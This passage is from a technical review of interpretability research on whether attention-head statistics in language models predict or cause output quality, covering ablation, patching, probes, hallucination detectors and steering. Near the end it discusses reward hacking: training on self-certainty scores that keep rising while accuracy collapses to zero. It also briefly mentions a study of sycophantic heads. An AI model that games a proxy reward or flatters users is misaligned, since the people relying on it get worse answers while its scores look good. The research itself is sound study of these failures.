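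An ablation can also be invalid because the code removes a head too late. The last step of an attention layer multiplies the heads' outputs by a matrix that mixes them, so a head's output has to be set to zero before that step. Suppose two heads output 2 and 1, and the matrix sends their sum to one entry of the residual stream and their difference to another, which gives (3, 1). Removing the head that outputs 2 should give (1, −1). Setting the first entry to zero after the mixing gives (0, 1), which doesn't correspond to removing either head. Huang found this error in existing code. The code's estimates of each head's effect had a correlation of only 0.06 with the correct estimates, and none of the five heads it ranked as most important were in the correct top five.

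### Patching, paths and gates

Activation patching copies a component's value from one run of the model into another, as in the last row of the table. The two prompts should differ in only one respect, so that any change in the answer is easy to interpret. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a common test that uses sentences such as "When Alice and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Researchers copy a head's output from a matching sentence with other names, then check whether the model now gives a different name.

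Patching tests whether a head's output is sufficient to change the model's answer, and ablation tests whether it is necessary for producing that answer. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports both tests for three types of head involved in working out an abstract rule from examples. Patching these heads changed the answers in predictable ways. Removing them in order of importance quickly brought the probability of the right answer to zero, while in the control condition it reached zero only after almost every head was removed.

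The main limitation of patching is that it needs matched pairs of prompts. These are easy to write for names in a sentence but, as Nam and colleagues point out, much harder for varied mathematics problems. An open-ended request for an essay has no natural counterpart.

Path patching is a narrower version that changes a head's output only in the input to one later component and holds everything else at its original value. Suppose the head in the example adds 1.2 to "Paris" directly and another 0.8 through a later head that takes its output as input. Ordinary patching measures the total of 2, while path patching can measure each route separately. This helps explain how a head affects the answer, but there are many routes. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has about 500,000 pairs of heads in different layers.

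Nam and colleagues designed causal head gating to work without matched prompts and to account for how heads interact. It multiplies each head's output by a number between 0 and 1, called a gate. The method keeps the model's own parameters frozen and adjusts all the gates together to make the correct text in a dataset as probable as possible. A head that has no effect on the task could end up with any gate value, so the method fits the gates twice, with a slight push towards 1 the first time and towards 0 the second.

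| Type of head | Gate when pushed towards 1 | Gate when pushed towards 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitating (helps the task) | Near 1 | Near 1 |
| Interfering (harms the task) | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Irrelevant | Near 1 | Near 0 |

In four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the method classified an average of 63% of heads as irrelevant to a set of syntax tasks and 26% as facilitating. For mathematics, it classified 39% as irrelevant and 53% as facilitating. Removing heads in order of their scores changed the probability of the correct text as expected.

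The same head often got different labels when the team repeated the fitting from a different random start. In Llama 3.1 8B, 68.5% of heads were facilitating for syntax in at least one of ten runs, but only 1.4% (about 14 heads) were facilitating in all ten. For mathematics, the figures were 75% and 25%. The model apparently contains several overlapping sets of heads that can each do the task, so whether one head matters depends on which others are active. The method also describes a head's role over a whole dataset and doesn't test whether the head behaves differently when the model makes a mistake.

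### Heads that long-context answers depend on

In 2024, Wu, Wang and colleagues identified a small share of heads that a model relies on to find information in a long text, and called them retrieval heads. Their test hides a sentence (the "needle") in thousands of words of other text and asks the model about it. A head gets a high score if its largest attention weight falls on a token in the needle and the model outputs that same token.

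This rule finds heads that copy words. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) argues that it misses heads that attend to one word but make a different one more likely. In the paper's example, a text connects someone called Yuki with the Eiffel Tower, and the answer to the question is "Yuki". A useful head might attend to "Eiffel Tower" but add information to the residual stream that makes "Yuki" more likely.

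Their method, LOCOS, scores each head by how much it raises the logit of the correct answer. The contribution of source token $j$ is

$$a_{ij}\,\big(u \cdot f(x_j)\big)$$

As before, $f(x_j)$ is what token $j$ would add to the residual stream at full attention, and $u$ is the vector that the model uses to compute the answer's logit. In the paper's illustration, one head gives the needle 0.30 of its attention but contributes almost nothing to the answer, while another gives it only 0.08 and contributes 1.3. LOCOS ranks the second head higher. To find heads that use the needle in particular, it adds up the contributions from the needle and subtracts the average contribution of equally long stretches elsewhere in the text.

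The team then removed the top-ranked heads and tested the models on NoLiMa, a benchmark in which the question and the needle share few words. The table shows results for Qwen3 8B, which has 1,152 heads. The score measures the overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer.

| How the 50 removed heads were chosen | Score |
|---|---|
| No heads removed | 0.401 |
| Wu's rule, applied to NoLiMa | 0.337 |
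| Wu's rule, applied to literal copying | 0.292 |
| LOCOS with attention weights only | 0.148 |
| Full LOCOS | 0.000 |

Removing random heads never lowered the score below 0.358. Removing heads that raise the answer's logit mainly by reading other parts of the text did not cause the same damage either. The damage therefore came from losing heads that use the needle, not just any heads that favour the right answer.

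The ranking in the fourth row of the table, which is relevant to the dispute over attention weights, makes the same comparison between the needle and the rest of the text but ignores the value vectors. It still finds many of the important heads. In Gemma-3 27B it did better than full LOCOS, since removing its top 20 heads cut the score to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for full LOCOS. But only removing the heads chosen by full LOCOS caused a severe drop in all six models, so attention weights can be a good guide to which heads matter, but a less reliable one.

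Without the LOCOS heads, the models could still recall well-known facts and do simple arithmetic. These control questions are short, so they don't rule out a more general failure with long inputs. On two other long-text benchmarks, removing the LOCOS heads lowered the accuracy of Qwen3 8B from 0.55 to 0.08 on one and from 0.62 to 0.20 on the other. Results for other models were more mixed. On one of these benchmarks, Wu's heads mattered more than the LOCOS heads in both Gemma-3 models and in OLMo-3.1.

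The "mean ablation" in these experiments is also unusual, because Gema and colleagues replace the head's query with an average query and leave the keys and values alone. The head still passes on information, but the current token's query no longer determines where it attends.

This is strong evidence that the heads matter as a group, but much weaker evidence about any single head. Removing the top five lowered the score only from 0.401 to 0.321. When the team ranked the heads of Qwen3 8B by activation patching instead, only two of the top ten matched the LOCOS ranking. LOCOS also scores heads only on questions that the model answered correctly, so it can't show whether a head contributes less when the model is wrong, which is the difference a quality detector depends on.

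Experiments on models that interpret images test output quality more directly, because they measure errors. *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (2026) used patching in five models to find heads that promote hallucination and heads that resist it. On 500 new examples, removing the promoting heads lowered the hallucination rate and removing the resisting heads raised it, while removing random heads changed it little. Groups of heads can therefore contribute to mistakes as well as to correct answers.

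### Why removing one head often changes little

*Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019) found that removing most heads one at a time had little effect on a model's performance. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), an overview of the method, credits that paper with the basic procedure of removing a head and measuring the change. Later work on newer models partly supports the 2019 finding. For example, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues removed nearly a fifth of the heads in one model with almost no loss of accuracy.

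These heads may contribute to quality even if removing them changes little, because other heads may carry the same information or later components may compensate for the missing head. Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied this compensation, which they call self-repair, in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*.

They begin with a head's direct effect, the amount that its output adds to the correct token's logit without passing through any later component. If nothing else changed, removing the head would lower the logit by that amount. Self-repair is the part of the expected loss that doesn't occur:

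$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

In their example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5, but the logit falls by only 0.2 when they remove it. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

In the example with Paris and Rome, the head's direct effect is 2. Suppose zeroing it causes later components to add 1.5 to the logit for "Paris". The logits become 2.5 for "Paris" and 1 for "Rome", and the probability of "Paris" falls only from 0.88 to 0.82. A researcher seeing this small change might call the head unimportant, although it supplied the entire preference for "Paris" in the intact model.

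Rushing and Nanda found self-repair on ordinary text in models ranging from 124 million to 7 billion parameters, mainly among heads in later layers. It is usually incomplete and varies greatly from token to token. Sometimes the compensation exceeds the loss, so the model does better without the head.

Part of self-repair needs no reaction from any other head. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number $S$ that grows with the stream's length. If a head's output points in the same direction as the rest of the stream, removing it makes the stream shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number, $S'$, and everything that remains gets slightly larger:

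$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this mechanism may account for about 30% of self-repair.

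A head may therefore contribute to the output even if ablating it has no visible effect. Holding later components at their original values prevents them from compensating for the missing head. Removing several heads together can also expose backups. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong), identified three heads across two layers that could substitute for each other. If researchers had removed only one, the other two could have made up for its loss.

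Self-repair can also cause false alarms in a quality detector that relies on a head's statistic. A head that normally contributes to right answers may fail on a question while the rest of the model compensates and still produces the right answer.

### Shifting head outputs towards true answers

Another way to test whether heads that predict quality also cause it is to find heads that predict truthfulness and then change their outputs. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) did this in *Inference-Time Intervention* with LLaMA 7B, an early open-weight model from Meta with 1,024 heads. They reorganised TruthfulQA into 5,918 pairs, each containing a question and an answer that was either true or false.

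A separate linear probe was trained on each head's output at the last token of the answer. Many probes did no better than guessing, but the best one, for a head in layer 14, was right 83.3% of the time. A single probe on the outputs of all 1,024 heads was only slightly better, at 84.4%. This is some of the best evidence that one head can be enough to predict quality. However, a head's output is a list of 128 numbers, which holds much more information than an average attention weight. The model was also reading answers from the benchmark, not writing its own.

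The team then chose the heads with the most accurate probes, usually 48, and added a fixed vector to each head's output while the model wrote its answers. They compared several directions for this vector and tuned its strength for each direction.

| Direction of the shift | Truthful answers | Truthfulness × informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | 31.6% | 30.5% |
| Random | 32.3% | 31.2% |
| The probe's own direction | 36.3% | 34.8% |
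| From the average false answer to the average true one | 45.1% | 42.3% |

The last column is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, because a model could otherwise score perfectly by always replying "I have no comment." In Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, the shift raised this score from 32.5% to 65.1%.

The random direction had almost no effect, so the improvement doesn't come from just disturbing the heads. But the direction that best predicts whether an answer is true helped much less than the difference between the averages, even though both were applied to the same heads.

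It is also unclear whether these heads normally make the model truthful. As Li, Patel and colleagues point out, shifting any number of heads in a layer amounts to adding one constant vector to the residual stream. The experiment shows that this vector affects the answers, but not that the heads' original outputs have the same effect, or that the model would be less truthful without the heads. The choice of heads did make some difference, since shifting the selected heads gave a combined score of 42.3%, compared with 35.4% for shifting all of them.

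If probe accuracy is a good guide to where an intervention works, more accurate probes should identify heads where intervening works better. *Non-Linear Inference Time Intervention* (2024) follows this reasoning and replaces the linear probes with small neural networks. It also changes which tokens the probes and the intervention use, so a better result would not show that more accurate probes caused it.

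In speech recognition, *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) directly compared how well a probe on each layer predicted a speaker's characteristics with how much it helped to shift the values in that layer. For sex and gender in Whisper, OpenAI's speech model, the rank correlation between the two measures was 0.004. The probe worked best at layer 9 and the intervention at layer 23. For age in HuBERT, another speech model, the correlation was 0.64 and the best layers were 13 and 12. Probe accuracy can therefore be a good guide to where to intervene or a useless one, depending on the model and the characteristic. These results compare layers, though, and single heads could behave differently.

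Most of the evidence suggests that the heads that predict correct reasoning don't cause it. *ChainSearch* (Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with 3 million parameters and 22 heads to solve a number puzzle. In one example, the model has to make 425 from 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75, and the answer is 10 × 50 − 75. The model writes out each step and can go back after a bad one, such as 6 × 75, which leads to a dead end.

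Probes on the model's internal values predicted whether the final answer would be correct, with an AUROC that was above chance early on and rose to about 0.94 by the end. Shifting those values rarely helped. No shift of the heads corrected more than 5 of the 256 test problems, and the shifts that corrected 5 also made 3 or 4 correct answers wrong. Shifting all 22 heads along the probes' directions corrected 3 answers and made 7 correct ones wrong. A slight improvement could go undetected in a sample this small, but one as large as that seen on TruthfulQA would not.

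*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a similar failure in models that pass their values through the same layers repeatedly. None of its seven methods for choosing a direction related to correctness consistently changed the success rate on new questions, though the tests were small.

The difference between the tasks may explain the conflicting results. TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions, and a model may have learned both the truth and the myth, so adding a constant vector could shift its answer from one to the other. In a number puzzle, the right next step is different every time, so no constant vector can supply it. If so, a head could reliably indicate that a calculation has gone wrong without being useful for correcting it.

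### Whether causal features predict better

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison of causal and merely correlated signals. It examines the residual stream of Llama 3 8B, not single attention heads. In one of its five tasks, the model has to say whether an item's price lies between two amounts, which requires working out whether the price is above the lower limit and below the upper one.

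To locate such an intermediate result, they transferred part of the residual stream from one prompt to another and checked whether the answer changed as it should. They treated a part as causal if transferring it reliably switched the answer. They then trained the same kind of correctness probe on causal features, on unrelated "background" features from the residual stream, and on the last token of the prompt, a common choice in probing studies. They also altered the prompts without changing the task, for example by adding typos, switching languages or replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign.

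The table gives the AUROC, averaged over the five tasks for familiar prompts and over ten alterations for changed prompts. Token probability here is based on the first few tokens of the answer.

| Signal | Familiar prompts | Altered prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on causal features | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Probe on the last prompt token | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Probe on background features | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Token probability | 0.80 | 0.72 |

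On familiar prompts, the probe on causal features was barely better than the one on the last token, but on altered prompts it scored 0.07 higher. This supports the idea that a signal is more likely to transfer if the model uses it to produce the answer. The difference on altered prompts came entirely from three tasks involving prices, names in a sentence and facts about things. On a multiple-choice test and an instruction-following task, the two probes scored almost the same, probably because the causal features were at the last token.

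Counterfactual simulation was the strongest method overall, doing best on eight of the ten alterations. It takes the intermediate result from a new prompt and inserts it into several prompts that the model is known to answer correctly. If the model then gives the answers that the causal account predicts, it probably computed the intermediate result properly, so the method predicts that the model's answer to the new prompt is correct. But this requires running the model many times and knowing how it solves the task, which nobody knows for most kinds of writing.

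Some features in early layers strongly influenced the answer but predicted its correctness poorly on altered prompts. Huang, Tao and colleagues suggest that the model computes these features easily whether or not its final answer is right.

### How the two properties combine

A head may predict quality or not, and it may affect the answer or not, which makes four possible cases.

| | Affects the answer | Has little effect on the answer |
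|---|---|---|
| **Predicts quality** | A head that finds the needed fact and sometimes fails | A head that responds to difficult questions but passes on nothing useful |
| **Doesn't predict quality** | A head that does the same essential work on every question | A head that is idle on this task |

A head can matter without predicting quality. Suppose a head adds 2 to the correct answer's logit on every question. Removing it would cause many errors, but it behaves the same way whether the model is right or wrong, so its AUROC is 0.5 and the model's mistakes must come from somewhere else. The early-layer features that Huang, Tao and colleagues found are probably like this. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) offers a possible example among attention heads. Removing certain heads made the models less likely to repeat a prompt's false statement about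 an image, yet the heads' attention showed no consistent pattern linking the answer to either the prompt or the image. The researchers inspected examples and did not test any head statistic, so a predictive one might still exist.

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) found a clear example of the opposite case, heads that predict behavior without having the expected effect on it. They trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of brackets. In the training data, a model could succeed either by counting opening and closing brackets or by checking that they were properly nested. To see which rule each model had learned, they tested the models on strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but incorrect nesting. Some models had heads whose attention followed the nesting, and these models usually applied the nesting rule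 to the new strings.

Removing the heads showed that some of them suppressed the nesting rule that their presence predicted. In a second experiment, on models that turn English statements into questions, a similar attention pattern predicted the rule, but removing the heads did not change the behaviour. These patterns predict which rule a whole model has learned, not whether a particular answer is right. Still, an attention pattern can help predict what a model will do without being the mechanism that produces the behaviour.

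*Gotta Catch them all* contains a smaller example of a wrong guess about heads' roles. The researchers expected two heads to matter for particular kinds of sycophancy, but removing either had almost no effect. Another head in the same layer did matter, and they found it only through ablation.

Many heads probably neither predict quality nor cause it on any given task. Probes on many of LLaMA 7B's heads could not distinguish true answers from false ones, and causal head gating labelled most heads irrelevant for syntax. But those results come from different models and tasks, so they don't show that any particular head does neither.

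No one has fully demonstrated the remaining case, in which a single head both predicts quality and helps to produce it. This case is the most important for a detector. The closest evidence comes from Bazarova and colleagues, who found that the heads TOHA selects overlap with the model's 25 strongest copying heads. In Llama 2 7B, 25 heads are only 2.4% of the total, so the overlap is much larger than chance would produce. Copying heads also plausibly cause faithful answers, since removing Wu's retrieval heads damages answers based on long texts.

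But the link has two gaps. First, copying heads are defined by how they behave, and Bazarova and colleagues did not remove any heads from the model to see whether its answers got worse. (Their "ablation studies" change parts of the detection method, much as van Dijk removed heads only from a probe.) Second, copying heads may not be the heads that matter most. In Qwen3 8B, removing the heads selected by Wu's copying rule did far less damage than removing those selected by LOCOS.

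One experiment could measure how much the heads that predict quality overlap with the heads that cause it. Researchers would take a single model and a set of questions with checkable answers. On half of the questions, they would measure how well each head's statistic predicts correctness after controlling for length. On the other half, they would remove each head in turn by resample ablation and record the change in the log-probability of the correct answer. With 1,024 heads and 1,000 questions, this takes about a million runs of the model, none of which requires generating new text. They would then repeat the ablations with later components held fixed, so that self-repair could not hide a head's effect.

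The main result would be the rank correlation between predictive strength and causal effect over all heads. A simpler check would count how many of the 50 most predictive heads are also among the 50 with the largest effects. If the two properties were unrelated, the average count would be about 2.4, and a count of six or more would be unlikely. Removing the predictive heads as a group, and comparing the result with removing random groups from the same layers, would help reveal heads that can compensate for each other's loss.

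Even a large overlap would not prove that a drop in the statistic causes the error, because a head can matter for reasons unrelated to the weight being measured. To test whether it does, researchers would have to change the weight. In the falcon example, they could restore head 25's attention to its usual level just before the model chose "falcon", reduce the head's other weights so that the total stayed at 1, and check whether "dagger" became more likely. If it did, the drop contributed to the mistake; if nothing changed, the cause would lie elsewhere in the model.

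## How far a head statistic can stand in for quality

A head statistic can be useful whether or not the head helps to produce good answers, but different uses need different evidence. Flagging doubtful outputs for checking requires a statistic that separates good outputs from bad ones across the questions users ask. Most of the published evidence concerns this use. Generating several answers to one question and keeping the best-scoring one works only if the statistic ranks those answers by quality. Developers could also steer or train the model towards text that scores well, but the statistic would then have to keep tracking quality at values the model rarely reaches otherwise.

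### Flagging doubtful outputs

In tests by Ostmeier and colleagues, the plain average of the trace over all heads had a mean AUROC of 0.736. To see what this means in practice, suppose that 400 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and that the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width whose centres are $d$ standard deviations apart. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\big(d/\sqrt{2}\big)$$

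where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. An AUROC of 0.736 corresponds to a $d$ of 0.89.

An operator who sets the threshold at the average score of the wrong answers catches half of them, or 200, but also flags about 19% of the right answers, or about 112. Of the 688 answers not flagged, about 29% are wrong, compared with 40% of all the answers. Lower thresholds catch more errors but require much more checking.

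| Wrong answers caught | Right answers flagged | Answers left unchecked | Error rate among those left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 112 | 688 | 29% |
| 320 | 288 | 392 | 20% |
| 360 | 391 | 249 | 16% |

This is better than checking at random, since 312 random checks would find only about 125 errors. But the operator has to check three-quarters of the answers to get the error rate down to 16%.

The AUROC of 0.736 is for all heads together, not one chosen head, and AUROC varies widely between models. At Qwen3 8B's AUROC of 0.821, a threshold that caught 200 errors would also flag only about 58 right answers. At Llama 3.1 8B's 0.536, it would flag about 270, and the error rate would fall only to 38%. False alarms are also a bigger problem when errors are rare. If only 50 of the 1,000 answers were wrong, a threshold that caught 25 of them at an AUROC of 0.736 would also flag about 177 right answers,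 or about seven for every error caught.

AUROC doesn't help the operator choose a threshold. A fitted probe makes that choice easier because it outputs the probability that an answer is correct. Van Dijk measured how far these probabilities were from the actual share of correct answers. The average gap was 0.04 to 0.06 on school mathematics and mostly below 0.10 on HotpotQA, although each probe was tested on the same dataset it was fitted to.

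A broader comparison is less encouraging. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* tested 46 uncertainty measures, including RAUQ and Attention Score, on three models with up to 13 billion parameters. The tasks were staying faithful to a source, answering short factual questions, writing long factual answers, and declining to describe things that don't exist. The link between uncertainty and hallucination varied widely and was often weak, and the measures' ranking changed considerably between tasks and models.

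Finding the wrong words within an answer is harder than flagging the whole answer, because most of the words are correct. In *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025), the detector based on context share consistently had the lowest F1 score of the methods compared. It had learned to label nearly everything as supported.

### Errors made with confidence

Most of these scores measure some form of uncertainty, so they tend to miss confident mistakes, such as the common misconceptions RAUQ missed on TruthfulQA. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) attributes hallucinations to four causes: false knowledge, missing knowledge or reasoning ability, overly random sampling, and a failure to stay faithful during generation. It argues that uncertainty often reveals the last three, but that errors from false knowledge usually come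 with low uncertainty.

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) similarly found that uncertainty-based detectors gave higher hallucination scores to responses that expressed uncertainty than to confabulations, which are wrong but confident. These detectors are therefore best at finding answers that a reader would already distrust. Among the uncertainty signals tested, those from inside the model were the best at detecting confabulations, and the uncertainty expressed in the text was the worst. This favours internal signals generally, though not attention weights in particular.

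Confident errors limit how well any such detector can do. Suppose half of the 400 wrong answers have the same distribution of scores as the right answers. Even if the other half all scored below every right answer, the AUROC would be only 0.75. Removing the 200 lower-scoring wrong answers would leave 800 answers, of which 25% would still be wrong.

One way to catch more of these errors is to carry uncertainty forward from earlier tokens, as RAUQ does. *HalluEntity* (2025) examined a related method, Focus, which passes uncertainty from earlier tokens to later ones according to the attention between them. Focus missed fewer hallucinations towards the end of sentences but raised more false alarms there. Uncertainty about an early token can raise the uncertainty assigned to a correct later one. Vazhentsev and colleagues recommend using RAUQ alongside external verification and human oversight.

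### Choosing among answers to one question

A head statistic partly reflects how difficult the question is. On TriviaQA, van Dijk's probe had an AUROC of 0.767 when it used attention over the prompt alone and 0.871 when it used attention over the answer alone. Averaging attention over both gave 0.822, probably because prompt tokens dilute the more informative answer tokens.

The prompt-only score can't help choose between answers to the same question. Because of causal masking, the attention weights within the prompt don't depend on what comes after it, so every answer gets the same score. The answer-only score could rank answers, but its AUROC of 0.871 doesn't show how well it would do so, because van Dijk tested only one answer per question.

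The same problem affects language models that grade answers. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives an example in which four answers to one prompt have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. Choosing at random gives an average quality of 0.74, and nearly all the possible gain comes from identifying the best answer. A grader whose scores reflect only how easy the prompt is would give all four answers similar scores.

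In *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think*, Han, Shan and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test of attention as a stand-in for quality. They sampled several answers to each mathematics problem and trained a network with about 46 million parameters to score right answers above wrong ones. The network, called APRM (Attention Process Reward Model), uses final-layer hidden states and attention weights averaged over all heads in the last few layers. To see how much attention contributes, they shuffled the attention weights and left the hidden states unchanged.

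| Model that wrote the answers | Pairs ranked correctly | After shuffling attention |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 78.6% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, APRM not trained on altered attention | 76.4% | 76.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 85.3% | 75.7% |

APRM can clearly rank answers to the same question, but the drop after shuffling exaggerates the role of attention. The researchers trained APRM partly to give lower scores when they altered the attention weights, so shuffling could disrupt its ranking for that reason alone. Without that part of the training, APRM was only 2 points less accurate and shuffling made almost no difference, so the hidden states seem to supply most of the signal. The experiment also doesn't test any individual head, since APRM averages the heads first.

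Attention could still carry information about quality that token probability misses. *Reasoning or Fluency?* (2026) used token probabilities to choose among several solutions, then repeated the choice with attention between reasoning steps blocked. Accuracy on most benchmarks changed by less than 1.3% for the Qwen and Llama models, but fell by nearly 7% for Phi. For Qwen and Llama, token probability therefore seems to be a poor measure of whether one step follows from another. A head that links the steps might provide a better one, but the experiment did not test such a head.

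For open-ended writing, choosing among samples by any simple score may not help much. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) compared three selection methods that use no reward model and found that none did better than a single sample on open-ended text. It attributes this to a lack of useful variation between the samples.

### Steering the text as the model writes it

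Some of the best evidence that attention weights can improve outputs comes from Chuang and colleagues, who used context share to guide a model's writing. The model writes eight possible continuations of eight tokens each, and a probe scores each one using the context share of all 1,024 heads. The model keeps the best continuation and repeats the process. The probe can't choose individual tokens because the model computes its attention weights before it picks the next token, so the weights are the same for every candidate.

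The team trained the probe on news summaries from CNN/DM and tested it on XSum summaries, Natural Questions and MT-Bench. The table compares the probe with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, and with other ways of scoring the continuations. The first two columns give the percentage of correct outputs, and the MT-Bench scores are out of 10.

| Decoding method | XSum | Natural Questions | MT-Bench, faithfulness | MT-Bench, overall |
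|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 49.0 | 71.2 | 6.08 | 5.10 |
| Guided by hidden states | 47.5–48.9 | 73.0–73.9 | 5.49–5.71 | 4.91–5.16 |
| Guided by a large text-comparison model | 59.0 | 74.2 | 6.12 | 5.03 |
| Guided by context share | 58.6 | 74.2 | 6.27 | 5.10 |

Choosing continuations by context share reduced the number of summaries with unsupported claims from 510 to 414 out of 1,000. This worked about as well as using a text-comparison model trained on roughly 700 times as many summarisation examples. Choosing continuations by hidden states didn't improve the summaries at all, so the improvement doesn't come from sampling alone. GPT-4o labelled the probe's training data and graded the summaries, so the probe could have learned some of GPT-4o's mistakes. That can't explain the 3-point gain on Natural Questions, where the team compared answers with reference answers.

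Each choice in this experiment is between continuations of the same text, so question difficulty can't explain the gain. Context share must contain some information about which continuation is better. But this information comes from a probe on every head, and it concerns faithfulness. The overall MT-Bench score didn't change, and the faithfulness score rose by only 0.19 points on 50 questions.

The same probe also raised the XSum accuracy of a larger model, Llama 2 13B, by 3.2 points, after a regression mapped that model's 1,600 heads to the 1,024 that the probe takes as input. The probe brought no significant improvement when both the model and the task were new. The method needs 1,000 to 2,000 labelled examples and extra computing time for sampling, and it can't help when all eight continuations are wrong.

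Another approach adjusts the heads directly. *COMPASS* (2025) changes how strongly heads attend during generation, using a feedback signal that tracks how much the model relies on the supplied text. It reports lower hallucination rates without the need to generate several candidates.

### Why a good measure can be a bad target

Selecting outputs by an imperfect score raises quality by less than it raises the score. Suppose score and quality both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.4. The best-scoring of eight outputs is, on average, 1.42 standard deviations above the mean in score but 0.4 × 1.42 = 0.57 above it in quality. Within the top-scoring tenth of outputs, the correlation between score and quality falls to 0.18, because these outputs differ little in score.

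Choosing the top-scoring output from a larger set can also raise the chance of picking a bad output that the score overrates. For example, one output in 1,000 might be worthless but score higher than any normal output, perhaps because it just repeats a sentence from the source. The top-scoring output would then be worthless 0.8% of the time when chosen from eight outputs and 63% of the time when chosen from 1,000, although the score's correlation with quality in ordinary text is the same in both cases.

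Training makes this worse because it makes high-scoring outputs more common. The clearest examples involve token probabilities. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) examines a reward called self-certainty, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from an even spread. Van Dijk's statistic does much the same for attention weights. Training on self-certainty alone raised accuracy at first, but in runs with Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B, accuracy on MATH then fell to zero while self-certainty kept rising.

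In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), training on certainty raised the scores of right and wrong programs alike, so the gap between them shrank and the score became less useful for telling them apart. Training on correctness can even reverse the relationship. In *Momentum for Reasoning* (2026), a model trained this way ended up more confident at key tokens in wrong answers than in right ones. A detector may therefore need rechecking after any further training. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) concludes that a certainty reward is informative only if the model already gives good solutions a reasonable probability and its confidence tracks correctness on the intended task.

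No published test seems to train a language model on a single head's attention weights alone. Attention weights have another weakness as a training target, because different weights can produce the same output. Han and colleagues prove that this is possible whenever a text has enough tokens relative to the length of the value vectors. If each value vector has 128 entries, 130 tokens are always enough. They use the result to argue that rewards based only on text miss some of what happens inside the model. The result also implies that training could, in principle, improve a head's statistic without changing the head's output.

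Existing work that uses attention in training also uses other measures of quality. Han and colleagues added APRM's score to a reward for correct final answers and regularly retrained APRM as the model changed. With GRPO, a common training method, this raised the share of problems that Qwen3 1.7B solved at least once in eight attempts, averaged across benchmarks, from 52.6% to 56.0%. About two-thirds of that gain comes from three extra problems, two on the AIME competition and one on AMC, because the average gives small and large benchmarks equal weight. Average accuracy per attempt rose by 1.4 points for Qwen3 1.7B and 0.2 points for Qwen3 4B.

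Other methods use attention in training but judge quality by something else. *Reinforced Attention Learning* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) rewards a vision-language model for correct answers and moves its attention towards the patterns that accompanied them. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) asks a model which of two responses is better and uses its attention, averaged over heads, to decide how much each token should count in training, but the preference labels come from elsewhere. *MHSA* (2026) comes closest to using a detector as a target. It trains a small network to change a vision-language model's attention until a hallucination detector no longer flags it, but also penalises large changes and changes that make the model's answers worse.

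### Quality beyond correctness

Very few studies connect individual heads to coherence, style or human preference. Fomicheva and colleagues collected human ratings of translations, which are still the most direct evidence that one head's attention can track quality in a broad sense. The strength of that relationship varied greatly between languages. Ostmeier and colleagues did not test HeadEntropy on summaries, dialogue or code.

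APRM offers some evidence about coherence. Han and colleagues had another language model, GLM-5.1, rate 1,200 mathematics solutions from each of their two models. Among solutions with correct answers, APRM's score correlated with coherence at 0.39 for Qwen3 1.7B and 0.37 for Qwen3 4B, and hardly at all with length. After they controlled for the problem, the correctness of the answer and the length, the score explained about a tenth of the remaining variation in the overall quality of the reasoning. This is encouraging, but the ratings come from a model, the texts are all mathematics, and the hidden states may account for most of the result.

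Several other studies concern how a model reads text that has already been written:

- *Reward Is Enough* (2025) measured 2,048 heads in Qwen3 32B while the model read earlier answers along with their reward scores. It found 249 heads that attended more to high-reward answers and 348 that attended more to low-reward ones, compared with about 100 expected by chance. But the scores were in the prompt, so the heads may have been responding to those and not to the quality of the answers.
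- *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that two Llama 3.1 8B models, acting as judges, paid more attention to responses from the instruction-tuned version than from the base version. The paper suggests that the better quality of these responses is the reason but doesn't test this. Each judge also gave the other's responses less attention than the other judge did, so attention may partly reflect familiarity.
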